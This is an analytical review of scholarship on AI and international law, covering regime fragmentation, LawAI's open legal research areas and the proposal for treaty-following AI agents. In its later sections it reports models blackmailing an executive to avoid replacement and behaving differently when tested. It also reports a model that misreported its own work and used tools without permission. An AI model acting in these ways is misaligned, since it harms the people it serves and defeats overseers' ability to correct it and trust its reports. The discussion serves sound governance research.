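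Destruction means that AI helps wear down a body of law and nothing replaces it. Rayón-Viña's example is cyberweapons, which have no clear physical signature. Inspectors can't count malicious code the way they count missiles, so states struggle to agree on limits they could verify. Governments or other groups can also use AI to attack the law more directly, by manipulating public opinion, undermining trust in elections or exploiting weaknesses in multilateral institutions.

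Maas was quite pessimistic in an earlier article, *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019). He thought legal development could in principle deal with many of the challenges AI posed, and that automated international law was unlikely. In practice, he expected AI to be destructive in key areas, because the gaps would be hard to patch and powerful states would gain capabilities that gave them less reason to comply with international law. By 2021 he also listed ways AI might help. Of the ten roles he described for AI in the international legal order, some would repair fragmentation ("patch", "cure") and others would make it worse ("accelerator").

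The claim about destruction is the hardest of the three to test. Chesterman thinks the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest point, but the causes he discusses are mostly political. They include Russia's use of the arguments for NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo to justify its own invasions. If a treaty fails in these conditions, it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed.

### Working with a crowded set of institutions

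Maas uses the idea of a regime complex because new rules for AI will join existing ones on human rights, trade, telecommunications, aviation and much else. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith 2026) similarly describes a variety of young and partly overlapping arrangements.

The book's last substantive chapter gives a five-step procedure for analysing such a system. Maas had already outlined this procedure in the dissertation. The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, whose history Chesterman recounts, would be a good test case for it.

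| Step | Question | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | Why might a regime emerge, and is it politically viable? | Campaigners organised from 2009, but the states best able to deploy such weapons tend to be least willing to accept limits |
| Existing landscape | Which institutions already deal with the issue? | Parties to a UN weapons convention took it up in 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017 |
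| Trends | Are the institutions drifting apart or coming together? | The UN General Assembly passed its own resolution in 2023, so a second forum is now involved |
| Consequences | How well does the arrangement work, and who accepts it? | Progress is slow, largely because states dispute what counts as an autonomous weapon and as "meaningful human control" |
| Strategies | What would make the whole more effective, resilient and coherent? | Small groups of like-minded states could settle norms first |

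Maas discusses using the strategy in the last row for military AI. He hopes that epistemic communities, networks of experts whose knowledge policymakers respect, can persuade governments to treat a new weapon as a matter for shared rules. Small, informal groups could then settle the norms, even if this led to more fragmentation. Chesterman objects that this takes time, which the rest of the world may not have. The procedure was still useful here because it located the main obstacle in the first row. Another forum would not make the states with the best weapons more willing to limit them.

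In the book, Maas seems to favour having many institutions more than he did in the 2020 study. There, Cihon, Maas and Kemp weighed the arguments on both sides and concluded that the outcome would depend on how well states designed a central body. Rayón-Viña reports that Maas now sides with the defenders of polycentric governance because he thinks many centres are more flexible and adapt better to fast technical change. Chesterman sees the same emphasis and calls it a "very glass-half full" view.

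The shift may be smaller than it looks. Rayón-Viña also says that Maas considers a fragmented system the most realistic outcome, which is a forecast rather than a preference, and the 2020 paper makes the same forecast. In the self-interview, Maas claims only that governance can be effective without a single comprehensive global treaty. The dates also make a change of mind less likely, since he was finishing the dissertation in the year the joint paper appeared. Some of the difference could come from writing without co-authors.

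### Capabilities before techniques

Maas says he is not offering a policy blueprint, but according to Chesterman, he doubts that states should ban AI techniques, because most of them have both civilian and military uses or do not correspond to any identifiable harm. Red lines have a better historical record, though someone has to specify the harm they are meant to prevent. A red line on the use of AI in nuclear command and control seems to be gaining support.

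For advanced AI, Maas proposes focusing on capabilities. This is consistent with his 2023 report on definitions, in which he preferred regulating capabilities or social effects to regulating technical design. It fits less well with the argument about sociotechnical change, that regulators should start from impacts. One plausible way to reconcile them is that the impacts of a very capable system could be too severe to wait for. Capabilities are the next best target because officials can look for them before release and they do not depend on any one algorithm.

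That only works if somebody can test the system. By the time Chesterman wrote, the Trump administration, worried about cybersecurity, had arranged for the government to examine frontier models before release. But the scheme was voluntary, and the benchmarking process was classified, so outsiders could not check the results.

### The critics, and Maas's earlier answers

Chesterman's review centres on who would carry out any of this. He found more than 400 uses of "we" in the book, in sentences about what "we" should do, but no mention of an architect. Much of this is ordinary academic shorthand. But "we" obscures the fact that states and companies have different powers and often little reason to use them for a common purpose. Companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed themselves to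 making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Maas acknowledges a "strong private sector dynamic" and briefly discusses regulatory capture, but Chesterman considers this far too little. This is his best criticism, because a framework about AI disrupting governance should cover the shift of power from governments to companies in depth.

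Maas answered a related question in the December 2025 self-interview, before either review came out. The question was, in effect, whether the state of the multilateral system made a book on international governance pointless. He said it did not, because governance does not have to take the form of a comprehensive treaty, what is politically possible has shifted suddenly before and could again, and many of the book's lessons also apply to domestic law.

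The point about domestic law partly answers Chesterman's objection. He says himself that the leading companies are based in a few jurisdictions, so a few national governments could regulate them without waiting for the rest of the world. American export controls on advanced chips show that at least one of those governments can act when it wants to. But its policy can also change. The Biden administration extended controls to the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

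Chesterman also thinks that Maas's wariness of simple solutions makes it hard to see what problem he is trying to solve. For Chesterman, the problem is the absence of red lines, especially against uncontrollable AI. Maas does discuss red lines, as Chesterman's page references show, but he avoids setting substantive goals for AI regimes because these may change over time. People who disagree about the goals can therefore still use his framework, but it doesn't tell governments where to draw red lines.

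Chesterman found only one substantive paragraph on the Global South and a few pages on China, and he admits that his own review has the same gap. The gap is serious in a book about global governance because the UN estimated in 2024 that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and that a hundred states were party to none. Maas does look beyond the United States and China. Rayón-Viña mentions his discussion of "challenger" states that invest heavily in their own models, but the ones she names (the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, France, South Korea and Singapore) are all rich. None of Maas's three answers addresses this gap.

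Rayón-Viña worries most about capacity. To use the framework, an administration needs analysts who can tell one kind of problem from another and coordinate across departments, and many don't have them. Maas expects epistemic communities to help, but she notes that he does not explain in detail who would build this expertise, pay for it or oversee it. The governments with the fewest specialists would probably depend most on outside experts, and companies can afford to employ many of them.

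She also asks why anyone who profits from secrecy or speed would agree to be restrained, and thinks Maas says too little about who wins and loses from each reform. In the self-interview, he comes closest to an answer when he remarks that political conditions can shift suddenly. Chesterman makes a darker version of this point, arguing that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each required a world war, although he allows that the Montreal Protocol shows swift action is sometimes possible. If he is right, better design will not persuade reluctant governments and companies to act, but which plans are ready when a crisis forces them to act could matter a good deal.

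## Where legal researchers can help: open questions and treaty-following AI

LawAI has teams for American and European law, and another called Legal Frontiers, which prepares legal proposals before governments need them. In *Future Frontiers for Research in Law and AI*, written for Legal Frontiers, O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025) listed topics the team had not yet taken up and invited other scholars to start on them without waiting. The list presents a joint view and does not separate Maas's opinions from those of his co-authors.

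The team wants to develop proposals that meet four tests. A proposal should be anticipatory, meaning that it responds to a reasonable forecast of the legal problems that further AI progress will cause. It should be actionable, so that researchers can make headway despite great uncertainty. It should be accommodating, meaning that it is useful to people with very different expectations about AI. And it should be ambitious enough to reduce some of the largest risks while letting society enjoy the benefits. The last two are hard to combine, because a proposal that tackles the largest risks has to assume something about what they are, and people who expect different risks may not want it.

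### Seven open areas

Maas's 2023 review found that the field had more accounts of the problem than concrete proposals. O'Keefe, Maas and Tay have since named seven areas where lawyers could contribute proposals.

One open question is how to govern AI that governments build themselves. Almost all existing proposals assume that private companies will develop the most capable systems, but in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Legal researchers could study how governments have controlled safety and security risks in their own high-stakes projects, then work out which existing checks and balances would apply to an AI programme. The answers may depend on whether the government runs the work or contracts it out, and on whether the military or civilians are in charge.

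Another gap is models that a company uses only internally, since most proposals apply when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. A lawyer could look for industries whose rules already cover comparable in-house activity and suggest which developers the rules should cover. In the United States, someone would also have to work out which inspections are allowed under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. The rules would have to let companies explore what a new model can do, and inspections should not make the model easier for spies to steal.

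O'Keefe, Maas and Tay are most doubtful about approval rules based on computing power, such as the licence for large training runs. They seriously doubt that such rules can keep preventing unapproved development. The rules became popular after the release of GPT-4, when training a leading model required one of a few large data centres that officials could watch. Developers have since become better at spreading training over many sites. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have also reduced how much centralised computing top performance requires. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, its American team still considers computing power a promising target for policy, so the doubt concerns this one use of it.

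They do not give up on approval altogether. Most people respect the laws that require a licence to drive, hunt or practise law, even though governments can hardly stop anyone from doing these things without one. A lawyer could study why these systems work, which of them most resembles AI development, and how much they limit privacy and liberty. One weakness in the comparison is that a single unapproved model might do far more harm than an unlicensed driver. Driving licences work tolerably well even though some people drive without one, because each of those drivers can do only limited harm.

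AI will probably also expose loopholes in the law, one of the effects Maas calls governance disruption, and exploit them before legislators can respond. Constitutions often make law-making slow on purpose, so researchers need to find procedures that close loopholes quickly without breaking those limits. Researchers can also study how officials can adopt AI in government quickly enough for it to be useful while taking enough care to keep it safe. LawAI has since opened a workstream on automated governance.

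AI that does lawyers' work could help citizens fight baseless lawsuits or oppressive officials, but it could also flood the courts with claims. The authors think some jobs, such as judging in a final court of appeal, should probably stay with people.

They concede that entrepreneurs, engineers and funders, not legal scholars, will make many of the most valuable contributions to technologies that defend society against dangerous AI. Lawyers can help mainly by finding and removing rules that make these technologies more expensive to develop or slower to spread.

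### How an agent would follow a treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) developed one proposal at much greater length in *Treaty-Following AI*. They built on law-following AI, which O'Keefe and co-authors had set out in a law review article that year. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal through many steps on their own, and a law-following agent obeys its user unless an instruction would break the law. Supporters consider the law a more legitimate standard than the policies that companies write for their own models, which most current alignment methods rely on, according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026). Maas and Olasunkanmi apply the idea to international agreements, proposing agents that would obey the government using them unless an action would breach a designated treaty.

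They hope such agents would help states overcome three obstacles to treaties on advanced AI. One is the need for intrusive monitoring. To check that a rival complies, a state would need to know how the rival instructs its AI systems, and few governments would reveal that. If the agents refuse orders that a treaty forbids, inspectors have less need to see the orders.

Promises to share the benefits of AI later are also hard to believe. States that lag behind could reasonably fear that a leading state would break its word once its lead became overwhelming. Maas and Olasunkanmi think treaty-following agents could make the commitment nearly irrevocable. This is the least convincing of their answers, because a government that no longer wants to share could switch off the agents that do the sharing.

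The third obstacle is loopholes. An agent loyal only to its government might exploit gaps in a treaty with or without an order, and other states could not tell which had happened. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, leak them to the press or hold back for fear of prosecution, but an AI agent may do none of these things. Even an honest government would therefore struggle to prove its good faith. A treaty-following agent would have to consider the treaty's purpose as well as its wording.

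Suppose two states agree not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, and one state's defence ministry then tells an agent to disrupt the other's military communications. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a method that would have the agent reason in writing before it acts:

1. The agent looks for treaty problems in the goal and in its own plan. The treaty does not plainly forbid the goal, but one way to achieve it runs through the control system of a substation.
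2. It finds the relevant clause and considers the plausible readings. "Attack" might mean only lasting damage, or it might mean any intrusion.
3. If the text does not settle the question, the agent consults other international law or the rulings of a body attached to the treaty, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to breach the treaty and compares this with the level of legal risk that the parties accept.
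5. If the risk is too high, it refuses the action and looks for another way to reach the goal. Otherwise it can go ahead.

A full legal analysis before every action would take a lot of computation. The authors suggest that agents could use rules of thumb in ordinary cases, as people do, or reuse stored reasoning from similar cases.

The proposal covers only agents that states deploy. Companies cannot sign treaties, and Maas and Olasunkanmi mostly leave private agents for later work, although they suggest that a treaty could require its members to regulate companies at home. This is a serious restriction when private companies build the most capable systems. Maas and Olasunkanmi also acknowledge that a government could cheat by having a nominally private operator run the agents that the government is not allowed to run itself.

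### Responsibility and interpretation

If an agent breaches the treaty anyway, there may be nobody who is legally responsible, because the agent is not a legal person and its acts might not count as the state's. This could also affect how the agent behaves. A company can correctly reason that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds states and not companies, and a clever agent might likewise conclude that a treaty between states does not bind it.

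Maas and Olasunkanmi reject making AI agents persons under international law. Even corporations generally lack that status, and a new legal person would make the responsibility of the state behind it less clear. States could instead grant agents personhood in domestic law, but the authors consider this unnecessary and likely to cause political disputes.

They would rather attribute an agent's acts to the state that deploys it, based on the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 and which courts treat as authoritative. Under these rules, a state is responsible for the acts of bodies that depend on it completely and of anyone acting under its effective control. An AI agent fits both descriptions fairly well, since it runs on computing power that the state provides and follows the state's instructions.

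Attributing an AI agent's acts to a state raises two difficulties. Under the Commission's commentary, an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group", and some scholars conclude that current law does not cover autonomous systems. Maas and Olasunkanmi answer that the act need not be entirely human, and that a person will usually have configured or instructed the agent. It is also odd to say that a state effectively controls an agent that might disobey it. They reply that a state can shut down an agent mid-task, which it usually cannot do with a militia. This argument holds only if the shutdown works. The simplest solution, which they also suggest, is to write the attribution rule into the treaty.

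The agent also needs a way to interpret the treaty. It could apply the ordinary rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, under which readers must interpret the words in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning in context and the treaty's object and purpose, and consider how the parties have since applied the treaty. States would not need to negotiate anything new, but the evidence needed for interpretation can be hard to find and easy to fake. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the Pravda network, a group of websites that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A state could plant false evidence about a treaty in the same way.

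The ordinary rules also leave room for bias. A neutral judge looks for the best reading, while a government's lawyer looks for a defensible one that suits the government. Few states would want an agent that ignored their interests, so two states' agents could follow the same treaty differently.

Alternatively, states could write special rules of interpretation into the treaty. They could define terms that have no settled legal meaning, such as "self-replication", and create a tribunal to guide the agents. The tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases. This looks like the better choice for a new treaty, because both sides' agents would work from the same rulings. But the parties would have to keep the tribunal running, which the WTO's members failed to do with its appeals body.

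### Would the agents comply?

Maas and Olasunkanmi thought the agents of 2025 were too brittle for their proposal, which they intended for more capable ones. Legal skill is becoming less of an obstacle. In 2025, AI-written submissions to a leading international law competition for students received average to superior scores. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) noted in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades in law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B in 2022.

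A harder problem is whether an agent that understands the law will keep obeying it. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal side of law-following AI is workable, because Spain and the United Kingdom already regulate investment funds that have duties but are not legal persons. The technical side is unproven. In an experiment, Anthropic placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where they faced replacement or a conflict with their operator's goals. All the major models did something harmful in at least some cases, such as blackmailing an executive, and direct instructions against this only partly helped. Other experiments suggest some models adjust their behaviour when they recognise a test. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law only while it expects someone to be watching.

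The same critique raises the old question of whether to follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter will tend to find loopholes, but following the spirit requires the kind of moral and social judgement that law-following AI was supposed to avoid needing. Treaty-following AI has this problem too, since the Vienna Convention makes a treaty's purpose part of its meaning. A narrow treaty that states its aims clearly would reduce the problem but not remove it.

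The worry about compliance gained new support in September 2026. OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* for the *Wall Street Journal*. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead more often without asking the user's permission, at times turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

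This is bad news for treaty-following AI in the near term, because a treaty is a much more complicated limit than a user's permission. It also means that states could not approve one version of an agent and assume that the next would comply as reliably. More encouragingly, the tests caught the problem before release. But a law that applied only at release would never have covered GPT-6.1 Astra, so rules on internal use are worth legal researchers' attention.

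Under a treaty, the tests would have to convince a rival as well as the developer. Maas and Olasunkanmi list several ways to check that a state runs the approved agents, such as confirming that nobody has changed a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or measuring how much energy a data centre uses. States would also have to look for hidden data centres, which brings back some of the monitoring that Maas and Olasunkanmi hoped to reduce. Checking which model a government runs could still be worthwhile, because it reveals less than reading the model's instructions. But they leave open how such checks would work on a government's internal networks, and without the checks the other state would have to rely on the government's promise.

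More than forty scholars debated law-following AI at LawAI's August 2025 workshop in Cambridge and reached no consensus. O'Keefe, Maas and Tay helped write the proceedings, so the proceedings are not independent, but they include plenty of criticism. Participants disagreed about whether liability would restrain companies that use AI agents. Few disputed that liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human agents, which supports the decision to begin with states.

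Participants also disagreed about the proposal to treat law-following agents as "legal actors", with duties but no rights. Some feared this would draw attention away from developers. Others thought an agent with duties would need at least some rights, such as a right to appeal. Treaty-following AI avoids this dispute because the duties stay with the state.

The participants' concern about overly strict enforcement still applies here. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and governments might feel the same about treaties. Under the law of war, the right level of caution is hard to choose because a weapon that is too permissive kills civilians, while one that wrongly rejects a lawful target may endanger the troops who rely on it.

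### Researchers or practitioners

Legal research on AI has many applicants. LawAI received 6,089 applications for its research fellowships in 2025, up from 638 the year before, while its staff grew from 20 to 28. But in *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, Radzaj (2026), a barrister, argues that progress depends more on political will than on research, and that lawyers can help build that will because they have access to legislators, judges and the media.

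Another version of this view holds that teaching AI safety to people who already do compliance work would achieve more than recruiting additional researchers. After a law passes, company lawyers, privacy officers and compliance staff have to turn it into procedures, and few of them know much about AI safety. The EU's data protection law, for example, required many organisations to appoint an independent data protection officer. When 25 authorities reviewed the role in 2023, they found officers who lacked resources, expertise or access to top management.

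The example only partly supports the argument. Training can give an officer expertise, but an officer who can only advise cannot stop a company that wants to go ahead. And if advanced AI arrives soon, decisions at a few leading developers may matter more than good practice across thousands of ordinary companies.

Research and practice also overlap more than the argument suggests. LawAI drafts model legislation, and its director advised the European AI Office on a code of practice for general-purpose AI. A study of how far inspectors may search an AI company would benefit from someone who has argued such cases in court. Research on treaty-following AI needs practitioners less for now, because there is no treaty for them to implement.

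Regulators may have the worst shortage of people. LawAI puts the annual budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at roughly $10 million, about a twentieth of the pay package Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher.
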